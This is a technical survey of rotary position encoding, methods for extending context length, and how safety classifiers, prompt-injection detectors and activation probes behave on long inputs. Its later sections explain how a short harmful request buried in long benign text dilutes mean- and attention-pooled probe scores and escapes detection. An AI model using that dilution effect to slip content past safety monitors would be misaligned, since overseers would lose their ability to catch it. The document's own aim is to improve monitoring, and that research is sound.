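An experiment by Huo and Li is weak evidence about extrapolation in ordinary rotary models. They trained small models on inputs of 768 tokens and tested them on inputs of 16,000. Perplexity on held-out text rose to 62.9 with standard RoPE, but only to 7.15 with a variant whose angles repeat every 256 tokens. Huo and Li attribute the difference to rotation angles that standard RoPE reaches for the first time on long inputs. But the rotary layers in these models attend only to the latest 256 tokens, and Huo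 and Li's own derivation shows that the rotary score depends only on the offset between tokens. Longer inputs therefore add no new offsets in those layers, so something else must have caused the difference.

All of these measurements come from causal models that generate text. The only basis for applying them to rotary encoders is that both use the same rotary formula, and an encoder's two-sided attention could make its losses larger or smaller.

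### Why perplexity can stay low while retrieval fails

Perplexity can stay almost the same when a model can no longer find facts far back in its input. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, and a model can predict most tokens from the few sentences before them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a distant fact, and the model's probability for that token falls from 0.9 to 0.001 because it can no longer find the fact. The average loss rises by ln(900)/1,000, or about 0.007, which raises a perplexity of 9.00 to only 9.06.

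*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* tested an extreme case by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token texts with a base of 500. At that base, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, so texts longer than those in training introduce no new angles. Perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, yet the model failed to retrieve information from texts as short as 1,000 tokens. The paper explains that a head with such a small base cannot favor similar keys at a distance, so the model relies on nearby tokens, which are enough for low perplexity.

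Chen, Wong and colleagues found a similar gap after fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 8,192-token texts without rescaling its positions. Perplexity was 7.21 at 2,048 tokens and 7.69 at 8,192. They then hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler text. After 10,000 training steps, the model could recover the passkey at least 20% of the time only if it was within 2,560 tokens of the end of the text.

Recent models show the same pattern at twice their native window. Tang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.25 for the Qwen3-8B base model at 32,768 tokens and 9.18 at 65,536. Although perplexity did not worsen, the model's accuracy at 65,536 tokens was only 41.6% on one RULER task with several competing keys and 12.4% on another. Perplexity rose sharply only at longer lengths, to 19.21 at 98,304 tokens and 79.37 at 131,072.

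The same experiment indicates how much of the retrieval loss comes from position. Tang and colleagues ran the same weights on the same tasks but remapped distant positions so that every offset stayed within the trained range. At 65,536 tokens, accuracy on the two tasks rose to 92.2% and 70.8%, while perplexity improved only from 9.18 to 8.63. The texts were equally long in both runs, so neither their length nor the amount of irrelevant material explains the difference.

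Retrieval is the more relevant measurement for a safety classifier. The classifier returns one verdict for the entire text, so missing a single harmful passage can make the verdict wrong even if the model processes thousands of other tokens well. If the model uses only the text near the token that produces the verdict, it can miss harmful content elsewhere and label a long document harmless.

Retrieval tests are an imperfect comparison for classifiers. A retrieval prompt specifies what to find, while a classifier has to recognize harm in any form. But a classifier does not have to reproduce an exact number, and a weak signal from the harmful passage may be enough to change its output.

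The tests in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* are closer to classification. In one, a model had to decide whether a string contained "ab" anywhere. Without position encoding, the longest length with perfect accuracy averaged 92.9 symbols. With RoPE, it averaged between 46.1 and 61.9, depending on the base. When only the last symbol mattered, RoPE did better than no encoding at six of the seven bases tested. RoPE therefore seems to help with patterns at a fixed short distance and to hurt when the decisive item can be anywhere. Harmful passages can also be anywhere in a document, but strings of a few symbols are very different from natural language.

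### Token 513 under other position schemes

Other ways of marking position fail differently past the training length. BERT's learned position table has no entry for token 513, so the software either stops with an error or cuts off the text. A developer can add rows, but their values are meaningless until the model has trained on longer texts. Silent truncation, as in Semalith v1.4, is more dangerous than an error because the classifier still returns a normal verdict.

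DeBERTa, the backbone family of Llama Prompt Guard 2, represents the distance between two tokens with a learned vector and uses the outermost vector for every distance beyond a maximum. The third version also merges some distances below the maximum. In its standard configuration, each distance up to 128 tokens has its own vector, and longer distances share vectors in groups that widen with distance. The model can therefore process token 513 without a new position vector. However, these vectors don't distinguish a distance of 600 tokens from one of 6,000. Reusing vectors also doesn't make the model accurate on long texts, because attention still covers more tokens than it did in training.

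ALiBi, a scheme by Press, Smith and Lewis, has no position vectors at all. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}-m\,r$$

The slope *m* is fixed for each head. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. The penalty for token 513 continues the same straight line, and distant tokens lose influence smoothly. ALiBi also works well on ordinary short texts. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, their 776-million-parameter ALiBi model averaged 42.6 on short tasks, and the RoPE model averaged 42.0.

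But the penalty makes distant passages hard to retrieve. In the head with the smallest slope, a key 512 tokens away has a penalty of 2, which reduces its unnormalized weight to 14% of its value at distance zero. At 8,192 tokens, the penalty is 32 and the weight shrinks by a factor of about 80 trillion. Unless the content score is high enough to offset the penalty, no head can attend directly to a harmful passage that far away, and information about it can reach the verdict only through intermediate tokens in successive layers.

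## Methods for extending the reach of rotary models

A developer who wants a rotary model to process longer texts can change its rotation angles, train it on longer texts, or both. Most methods that change the angles are designed to keep them within the range used in training. The example head from the earlier sections, with 64 coordinates and a base of 10,000, shows how these methods differ when the maximum text length grows from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The scale factor *s*, the new length divided by the old one, is 16 in this example.

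### Position interpolation

Chen, Wong and colleagues proposed position interpolation in 2023, at about the same time as a blogger called kaiokendev. The method divides every position by *s* before computing the rotation. When *s* is 16, token 8,191 gets position 511.9, so every offset stays below 512 and no pair reaches an angle it didn't reach in training.

Most of the resulting positions are fractions, which never occurred in training either, but they lie between positions that did. Chen, Wong and colleagues proved that the score at a fractional offset stays close to the straight line between the scores at the two nearest whole offsets. In the example head, the gap is at most 0.22 times the largest product of query and key length in any pair. Their bound for direct extrapolation is about 600 times larger. Both bounds are upper limits, so we can't infer from their ratio how much a real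 model's errors shrink.

The drawback is that neighboring tokens become hard to tell apart. Moving a key by one token now turns pair 0 by 3.6 degrees instead of 57. If the query and key are parallel in that pair, one token of distance now lowers the pair's contribution by 0.2% instead of 46%. Heads that find the previous token, like the ones Barbero and colleagues saw in Gemma, depend on this difference between neighboring tokens.

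Without further training, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 16.1 on books at four times its native length and 112 at eight times. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on long texts, perplexity fell to about 7 at both lengths, close to the original model's value at its native length. The fine-tuned models could also find a passkey anywhere in texts of up to 32,768 tokens.

However, accuracy on short texts fell. At an extension factor of 16, it dropped from 76.1% to 64.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only from 78.9% to 77.2% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Chen, Wong and colleagues suspect that BoolQ requires closer attention to word order.

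### NTK-aware scaling

A developer known as bloc97 suggested a way to spare the fast pairs, and Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, set out the mathematics. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. It implies that they have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs contain no rapidly varying components, and position interpolation removes those components. NTK-aware scaling leaves the positions alone and raises the base instead:

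$$b' = b\cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}$$

In the example, the new base is 10,000 × 16^(64/62), or about 175,000. Pair 0 keeps its rate, which does not depend on the base. The exponent 64/62 makes the slowest pair turn exactly 16 times more slowly. Pair *i* slows down by a factor of 16^(*i*/31), which is 4.2 for pair 16 and 8.6 for pair 24.

Those factors are too small to keep the slow pairs in range. Over 8,192 tokens, pair 24 turns 55 degrees, but it turned only 29 in training. Every pair from 16 to 30 also exceeds its training range, and only pair 31 stays within it. Peng and colleagues note that developers therefore have to set *s* higher than the ratio of the target length to the native length, and usually find the right base by trial and error. When Peng's team applied a factor of 4 to LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, perplexity was 3.84 at twice the native length and above 10 at four times.

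A variant called Dynamic NTK recalculates *s* for each input. A 300-token text gets a factor of 1, which keeps the original angles, and a 1,024-token text gets a factor of 2.

### YaRN

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", treats each pair according to the number of turns *r* it completes within the training length. Pairs above an upper threshold keep their rate, and pairs below a lower threshold slow down by the full factor *s*. Between the thresholds the new rate is a blend:

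$$\theta_i'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta_i}{s}+\gamma\,\theta_i,\qquad \gamma=\frac{r_i-1}{32-1}$$

Peng and colleagues found that the thresholds of 1 and 32 turns work for the Llama models. In the example head, pairs 0 to 3 complete more than 32 turns in 512 tokens and keep their original frequencies. Pairs 16 to 31 complete less than one turn and slow down by a factor of 16, as in position interpolation. Pairs 4 to 15 get a blend of the original and slowed frequencies. For example, pair 8 completes 8.1 turns, which gives it a γ of 0.23 and slows it down by a factor of 3.6.

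| Pair | Turn over 512 tokens in training | Over 8,192, unmodified | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 turns | 1,304 turns | 81.5 turns | 1,304 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 8 | 8.1 turns | 130 turns | 8.1 turns | 63.8 turns | 36.3 turns |
| 16 | 293° | 13.0 turns | 293° | 3.1 turns | 293° |
| 24 | 29.3° | 1.3 turns | 29.3° | 54.9° | 29.3° |
| 31 | 3.9° | 62.6° | 3.9° | 3.9° | 3.9° |

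YaRN creates new combinations of angles, although no single pair reaches an unfamiliar angle, since the pairs that turn further than before had already covered the full circle. At an offset of one token, for example, pair 0 turns as far as before, but pair 31 turns only a sixteenth as far. Position interpolation avoids such mismatches because it slows all pairs equally.

YaRN also sharpens attention. It multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 ln(*s*) + 1, which is 1.277 when *s* is 16, so the attention scores are multiplied by 1.277 squared, or 1.63. If one key scores 3 and all others score 0, that key gets 3.8% of the weight among 512 tokens but only 0.2% among 8,192. Sharpening raises the 0.2% to 1.6%. Peng and colleagues found the formula by minimizing the perplexity of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The adjustment adds no computation, because the software can build the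 multiplier into its stored sines and cosines. It applies to every head, unlike a later repair for guards that sharpens only selected heads.

### The three methods at a factor of 16

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-7B, extending its context window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. They measured perplexity on ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts, before and after 400 steps of fine-tuning. The row "YaRN without sharpening" shows results for a method they call NTK-by-parts. MMLU is a short multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%.

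| Method | Perplexity at 2,048, no fine-tuning | At 32,768, no fine-tuning | At 2,048, fine-tuned | At 32,768, fine-tuned | MMLU (%), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.05 | – | – | – | 35.7 |
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 | 27.7 |
| YaRN without sharpening | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 | 32.7 |
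| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 | 30.0 |

YaRN is the only method that works at the full length without fine-tuning. Every method lowers the MMLU score, and position interpolation lowers it almost to the level of guessing. Part of that loss probably comes from the brief training, since Chen, Wong and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps at the same factor and found almost no increase in perplexity on short book texts. But their BoolQ result shows that longer training does not prevent all losses.

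Low perplexity did not guarantee good retrieval in the tests described earlier. Peng and colleagues also found that Code Llama 13B, which uses a raised base, still retrieved a passkey at 128,000 tokens even though its perplexity gets worse beyond 100,000. They conclude that perplexity may be a poor guide to whether a model can attend to its whole input.

### Exact positions nearby and coarse ones far away

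Using a fixed scaling factor lowers a model's accuracy on inputs that did not need the extension. When Tang and colleagues applied YaRN to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, accuracy on the RULER tasks rose from 26.8% to 57.7% at four times the native window but fell from 74.7% to 62.2% at the native length.

Their own method, Jet-Long (July 2026), avoids this loss and needs no training. Keys within a local window, 2,048 tokens wide in most of their tests, keep their exact offsets. For keys farther away, the method divides the positions of both query and key by a whole number *G* and drops the remainder. *G* is the smallest whole number that fits the text into the native window:

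$$G=\max\left(1,\left\lceil \frac{L}{L_{\text{native}}}\right\rceil\right)$$

For the example head and a text of 8,192 tokens, *G* is 16. A query at position 5,000 moves to position 312 and a key at position 1,000 moves to position 62, so the head uses an offset of 250. The keys at positions 992 to 1,007 share position 62, so the rotation can no longer represent their order, although they keep their separate contents. When the text fits into 512 tokens, *G* is 1 and the model behaves as it did before.

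Switching from exact to coarse positions can make a distant key appear closer than a nearer one. If the example head had a local window of 128 tokens, a key 120 tokens away would keep its offset of 120, while a key 160 tokens away would get an offset of 10. The models seem to tolerate this, but not the loss of exact offsets for nearby keys. When Tang and colleagues removed the local window from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy on RULER fell below 5%.

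Jet-Long averaged 86.7% on RULER across six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with the Qwen3-8B base model. The unmodified model averaged 73.1%, YaRN 78.5% and Dynamic NTK 83.5%. Self-Extend, an earlier method that also groups distant positions but with a fixed group size, came closest at 84.7%. On the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, however, Dynamic NTK scored 77.6% at 64,000 tokens and Jet-Long 74.9%. Jet-Long also processes long inputs 7 to 12% more slowly than the same software without the split into near and far keys.

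For Llama-3-8B, 128,000 tokens is 16 times the native window, the same factor as in the example. At that length, Jet-Long reached 43.9% accuracy, Self-Extend 31.9%, YaRN 12.2% and Dynamic NTK 11.6%. The unmodified model scored zero, so all four methods helped, but even Jet-Long's accuracy was less than half of what the model achieves at its native length.

### Repeating the angles

Huo and Li change the architecture to keep the angles bounded. In six of their model's eight layers, each token attends only to the latest 256 tokens, with rotary positions. The other two layers attend to the whole text and have no position encoding. In the rotary layers, the position count restarts at zero every 256 tokens, so the model needs only 256 sets of angles however long the text is.

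Restarting the count causes an error at each boundary. Token 260 gets position 4 and token 250 keeps position 250, so the layer uses an offset of −246 instead of 10, which gives a different rotation at the usual rates. Huo and Li's harmonic version replaces those rates with ones that complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens. For the example head with its 32 pairs, the rates would run from 32 turns down to 1, with wavelengths from 8 to 256 tokens. Rotating by −246 steps then gives the same result as rotating by 10, so restarting the count has no effect and the harmonic version is ordinary RoPE with different rates.

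Huo and Li trained their models on 768 tokens and tested whether they could pick the correct passkey out of eight in 16,000-token texts. Both periodic versions were right at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 42% for YaRN and 13 to 14% for standard RoPE, which is close to chance. The periodic versions showed no loss in performance near the training length. On a novel, however, even the harmonic version had a perplexity of 113 at 16,000 tokens, compared with 390 for standard RoPE.

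The standard RoPE layers processed no new offsets either, so these results do not show that repeating the angles is what helps. The approach also requires training a new backbone, so it is of little use to anyone with an existing classifier.

### Staged pretraining and ModernBERT

Developers of new models usually train on short texts first and long ones at the end, because long texts take more compute. The main example among encoders is ModernBERT, the backbone of LeanGuard and several other detectors. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024) first trained it on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, with a rotary base of 10,000. They then raised the base to 160,000 in some layers and trained on another 300 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. This second stage made up 15% of the training tokens, a much larger share than in Qwen3.

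The new base is nearly twice the value of about 86,000 that NTK-aware scaling would give for a factor of 8 and a head with 64 coordinates. The larger base is consistent with Peng and colleagues' remark that the formula falls short of the target length, but this model also trained on the longer texts and could have adapted to either base.

Only every third layer received the new base. In these global layers, every token attends to the whole text. In the remaining layers, a token attends only within a local window of 128 tokens, so longer texts create no new offsets and the base could stay at 10,000. The local layers also make the model fast. On a consumer graphics card, ModernBERT-large processes 46,800 tokens per second in texts of 8,192 tokens, nearly three times as many as GTE-en-MLM, an encoder of similar size and window. In a classifier with this design, the token that produces the verdict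 can attend directly to a distant harmful passage only in the global layers.

Warner and colleagues tested long texts with MLDR, a benchmark in which the model must find the right long document for a query. In the usual setup, the encoder condenses each document into one vector. They fine-tuned the models on short passages alone in one run, and also on MLDR's long documents in another. A third setup, ColBERT, keeps a vector for every token and matches the query against all of them. The scores below are for the smaller version of each model.

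| Encoder | Maximum length | One vector, short fine-tuning | One vector, long fine-tuning | One vector per token, short fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 | 23.9 | 32.2 | 28.1 |
| GTE-en-MLM | 8,192 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| ModernBERT | 8,192 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.2 |

After short fine-tuning, ModernBERT's single vector is only slightly better than that of BERT, which reads one sixteenth as much text. Fine-tuning on long documents raises ModernBERT's single-vector score by 16.6 points. Not all of this gain comes from length, because BERT gains 8.3 points from the same documents while still reading only the first 512 tokens. Judging by the per-token score, ModernBERT's token vectors carry the information needed to find the right document even after short fine-tuning, but most of it is missing from the single vector. The single-vector and per-token setups use different training recipes,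 so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a classification head usually reads a single vector too, and adjusting the rotary angles would not recover the information that vector leaves out.

mmBERT, a later multilingual encoder with the same architecture, also has a window of 8,192 tokens. The developers of vLLM Semantic Router, software that directs requests to different language models, used YaRN with a factor of 4 to extend this window to 32,768 tokens. Their model card, *mmBERT-32K-YaRN* (2026), reports that retrieval accuracy "drops significantly" beyond a distance of 2,048 tokens. That distance is a quarter of mmBERT's original window, so unseen positions cannot be the only reason for the drop.

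### What the repairs offer a classifier

Encoders already screen long inputs. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same router classifying requests of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens for safety, and addresses the memory this takes. But the evaluations of the extension methods measure perplexity, retrieval, question answering and summarization, not how many harmful passages a classifier finds in a long text. Warner and colleagues note that encoders have few standard long-text benchmarks, since most existing benchmarks suit models that generate text.

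In *LongEmbed*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the case of a small classifier. They trained a rotary encoder, which condenses a document into a single vector, on texts of up to 512 tokens, then extended it to 4,096 tokens with Self-Extend and no further training. Its average score on six long-document retrieval tasks rose from 40.5 to 60.8. They also trained a matching encoder with BERT's learned position vectors, and the rotary one responded better to extension. So changing the positions can help an encoder trained only on short texts. Some of the gain comes from reading more of the document, because an encoder that stops after 512 tokens cannot represent a fact that comes later. A classifier that cuts off long prompts would gain in the same way.

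Retrieval is also easier in one respect, because a document's vector only has to match the query better than the vectors of other documents do, and those documents are all long too. A classifier compares its score with a fixed threshold, so a shift in all scores would change its false positive rate even if the ranking of documents stayed the same.

Fixed scaling creates a similar problem on short inputs. Position interpolation and YaRN with a constant factor change the angles for every text, including the short prompts that make up most of the traffic, so a threshold chosen before the change may no longer give the intended false positive rate. The BoolQ result is a reason for concern because a yes-or-no answer about a short passage is close to what a guard produces. Methods that set the factor by input length avoid this problem, and they suit an input classifier because it has the complete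 text before it starts. Short prompts then get the same scores as before, and the developer only has to retest the threshold on long ones.

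## Whether a classifier trained on short texts works at its backbone's full length

A developer who starts from a recent backbone may not need any of these extension methods. ModernBERT already accepts 8,192 tokens, so it seems possible to fine-tune it on prompts of at most 512 tokens and then run it on whole documents. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The position scheme accepts inputs of that length.
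2. The backbone's pretraining included inputs of that length.
3. Fine-tuning on short texts leaves the backbone's ability to read long ones intact.
4. The decision rule learned on short texts also gives the right verdict on long ones.

A developer can look up the backbone's position scheme and pretraining length, but has to measure how fine-tuning affects the model and how well the decision rule works on longer inputs.

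### Position scheme and pretraining length

ModernBERT meets the first two conditions, since it uses rotary positions and its pretraining ended with sequences of 8,192 tokens.

However, a model may use some parts of its pretraining length much better than others, as the early drop in the extended mmBERT's retrieval accuracy suggests. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that the pretrained backbone can use evidence from anywhere in a text of that length.

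### What short fine-tuning may do to the backbone

When a developer fine-tunes an encoder on texts of 512 tokens, the loss never depends on attention between tokens more than 511 positions apart. But the encoder uses the same query and key matrices at every distance, so each update also changes attention between tokens 5,000 positions apart. If an update helps on short texts but harms attention over long distances, training won't correct the harm. The harm may be small, because fine-tuning is usually brief and changes the weights only a little.

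The closest evidence comes from retrieval tests by Warner and colleagues, and it is mixed. After fine-tuning on short texts, ModernBERT still retrieved long documents well using token vectors, but not using a single vector per document. The fine-tuning may have damaged the backbone, or it may only have failed to teach the model to summarize a long text in one vector. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured in generative guards are equally ambiguous, because those guards depend on both the fine-tuned backbone and the decision rule.

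A direct test would train two classifiers on the same short texts, one with a frozen backbone and one with a fully fine-tuned backbone, and compare them on long texts. Developers can also avoid the problem by changing little or nothing in the backbone. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) retrained only the final layer of a large language model to detect requests about biological weapons. Training on short texts can't harm the earlier layers, because they don't change. The retrained model was about as accurate as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the large model's computation, but they did not report accuracy by input length.

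### A test that isolates the decision rule

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) come close to testing the decision rule on its own. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini, which accepts about a million tokens. They did not modify Gemini itself, so fine-tuning could not have damaged it.

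Gemini 2.5 Flash could also recognize attacks at this length. When prompted to classify the requests, it missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones. So if a probe does well on short attacks and badly on long ones, the likely cause is how it turns activations into a classification.

The training set contained 1,928 short attacks (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

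The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To build them, the team placed related software repositories before or after coding requests from real users. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A typical long prompt was at least 90 times as long as any short attack in training.

The table gives results in per cent for seven of the probes. All were trained only on short inputs, except the one marked "long inputs added".

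| Pooling method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, long inputs added | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Moving average, then maximum (linear probe) | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
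| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 82.14 |
| Rolling means, then maximum (selected probe) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |

The two simplest probes caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, so their decision rules did not transfer to long inputs. The short and long attacks came from different requests, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash missed similar shares of both.

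The rates reported for the short-trained probes are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks and 812 harmless long prompts. The long-trained probe's rates are not consistent with either number, so the team probably tested it on a different set, which makes the comparison between the two kinds of probe approximate.

### Why averaging loses a short attack

A probe gets one activation vector per token but has to return one score for the whole text, so it combines the tokens in a step called pooling. A mean-pooled linear probe scores each token and averages the scores.

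Suppose an attack has 60 tokens that each score +5, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags a text when the average is above zero. For a text of *N* tokens, the average is

$$\frac{60\cdot 5-(N-60)}{N}=\frac{360}{N}-1$$

The average token score is +0.80 at 200 tokens and falls to zero at 360. It is negative for anything longer, reaching −0.30 at 512 tokens, −0.96 at 8,192 and −0.9996 at 900,000. The attack tokens still score +5 each, but they make up a smaller share of the longer texts.

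Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. In this example, every harmless text averages exactly −1, and an attack in a 900,000-token text raises the average by 0.0004. The averages of real harmless documents differ by far more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues also attribute the weakness of mean pooling on long inputs to noise from the rest of the text, which drowns out the dangerous part. In their tests, a mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% as much to run as the main model. But those tests do not separate short inputs from long ones, so only the Gemini study measures the effect of length.

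The calculation also matters for encoders. Some classification heads average the vectors of all tokens, and applying a linear layer to that average gives the same result as applying it to each token's vector and averaging the outputs. The encoder mixes information between tokens before this step, so an attack can leave traces in the vectors of neighboring tokens. But training on only short texts does little to make the encoder spread those traces across thousands of tokens.

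### Attention pooling

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For each token it computes a harm score *v* and a relevance score *u*, and takes a softmax-weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{u_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The probes by Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through a small neural network, then add up the results of several heads, each with its own relevance and harm scores. Looking at one head is enough to understand the failure.

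In the example above, let the relevance of the attack tokens exceed that of the harmless tokens by *g*. The weighted average is then positive only if

$$g>\ln\frac{N-60}{300}$$

When *g* is zero, attention pooling is the same as mean pooling and the limit is again 360 tokens. The probe needs an advantage of 3.5 at 10,000 tokens and 8.0 at 900,000. Training on texts below 10,000 tokens does little to push the advantage up to 8, since 3.5 is already enough to classify every training text correctly.

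Adding long inputs to the training data reduced misses from 87.88% to 1.34%. Attention pooling can therefore represent a rule that works on both short and long inputs, but the classifier did not learn it from short inputs alone.

In the table from Kramár and colleagues' study, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. An appendix gives similar results for another way of choosing the threshold, with 92.21% of long attacks missed and no false alarms. Yet Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean false alarms. Elsewhere they describe the problem as dilution of the signal, which fits the results better.

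### Taking the maximum instead

If a probe takes the highest token score instead of an average, the example attack scores +5 at any length, because harmless text around it cannot lower the maximum.

Kramár and colleagues tested this by training a probe with attention pooling and switching to a maximum only at inference. This probe missed none of the long attacks. A probe trained on short texts could therefore still detect the attack tokens inside prompts of about a million tokens, so their activations had probably not changed too much for the probe to use. The attention probe missed the attacks because its pooling lost the signal.

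The switch also raised false positives on long prompts from zero to 43.97%. A long text contains more tokens, and any one of them can produce a high score by chance. If each harmless token has a probability *p* of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* at one in a million, a 500-token text causes a false alarm 0.05% of the time, but a 900,000-token text does so 59% of the time. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer text, *p* would have to be about one in 90 million. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

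The 20-head probe had the most false alarms. It flagged 1.12% of the short harmless prompts and 82.14% of the long ones. The requests in the long prompts came from the short test set, so the added code must have caused most of the alarms. This probe adds up the maximum scores of its heads, and each maximum can come from a different part of the text, so the scores from unrelated pieces of harmless code can add up to more than the threshold.

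The team used one threshold for all lengths. A higher threshold for long inputs might have removed many of these alarms, perhaps without causing many misses, since the probe missed no attacks.

### Smoothing before the maximum

Averaging over a few neighboring tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of chance scores. Cunningham and colleagues do this with an exponential moving average. They train the probe with mean pooling, but in use they score each token separately and update a running value:

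$$\text{EMA}_t=0.5\,s_t+0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

The text's score is its highest running value. In each running value, the latest token has half the weight, and the latest five together have 97%. In tests, this probe performed between two separate classifiers that took 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the main model. The mean-pooled probe was trained the same way, so the improvement came from the change in pooling.

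On long Gemini prompts, the same method missed only 1.73% of attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless prompts. Its memory is very short. In the example, a single harmless token that happens to score +5 among tokens scoring −1 lifts the running value to +2, which is enough for a false alarm. (Cunningham's team averages probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of raw scores, but a single token has half the weight in both versions.)

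The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average over each sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. If the weights are equal, a stray token scoring +5 raises its window's average only to −0.4, but a 60-token attack contains many windows in which every token scores +5. The probe still uses more than ten tokens of context, because each activation reflects all the text Gemini has processed up to that point.

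This probe, trained only on short inputs, missed 7 of 231 long attacks (3.03%) and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 1.5% to 6.1%, which is too wide to tell whether the probe is better or worse than others with miss rates of one or two per cent.

The balance between missed attacks and false alarms also depends on the threshold. When the team chose the threshold by giving missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the same type of probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts.

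Long test data is still needed. The team selected this probe after comparing test results that included long prompts, and on short prompts alone the ordinary attention probe looks about as good. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also arrived at a form of maximum pooling after trying about 2,500 designs. Its final probe was trained on short inputs, but the search used some long ones to score the candidates. That probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts.

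Maximum pooling is not always better. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention pooling did slightly better than the version with rolling means on a set of public classification tasks whose training and test texts came from the same source.

### What training on long inputs costs

Training the attention probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The main difficulty was memory. The team computes the activations once, stores them and normally loads the whole training set into the accelerator's memory. The long activations did not fit, so the team had to move data in and out of memory throughout training. For example, a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, stored at two bytes each, would produce about 41 megabytes of activations for a 5,000-token prompt and 7.4 gigabytes for a 900,000-token prompt.

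A 22-fold increase in expense may be acceptable to a developer who needs only one probe, but it matters more in research. Kramár and colleagues train 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and keep the best, and an automated search trains thousands more.

The figure does not apply to encoders, which have much shorter context windows. opus-research fine-tuned ModernBERT-large on 33,787 examples in 8.6 minutes on one H100 chip, according to its model card for *Opus Moderation 4 Neo*. Even if longer inputs made training take a hundred times as long, it would finish in about 14 hours on the same chip. For a small encoder, the shortage of labeled long documents is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation required.

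Developers can make long examples by placing labeled short prompts inside harmless documents, as the Gemini team did. They have to do the same with harmless prompts, or the classifier can learn that a long text or an abrupt change of subject means an attack.

### Injection detectors built on ModernBERT

Several injection detectors use ModernBERT or its multilingual relative mmBERT, and their model cards differ widely on how much text the detectors accept. GuardionAI makes the strongest claim, that its *ModernGuard-1* supports 8,192 tokens and can scan long retrieved documents "without segmentation". It recommends 2,048 tokens for speed, and its example code truncates the input there. The card doesn't give the input length used in fine-tuning. *PangolinGuard*, built on ModernBERT-large, also has a stated limit of 8,192 tokens.

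dannyliv, in *Agent Guard, ModernBERT-base (V3.2)*, gives a fine-tuning length of 1,024 tokens and tells users they can extend it when they run the model. This is the four-premise argument in practice. The backbone supports the longer input, but the card offers no evidence that the fine-tuned detector does. The example code cuts off the input at 1,024 tokens.

NeuralTrust, by contrast, fine-tuned mmBERT-small at 512 tokens for *Prompt Guard OSS Small* and warns against using the model on longer text without splitting the text into windows. opus-research likewise truncates inputs at 512 tokens, and itsVentie sets a limit of 256 in *Nano-Guard Classifier v1*. A detector built on an 8,192-token backbone therefore may not process inputs that long.

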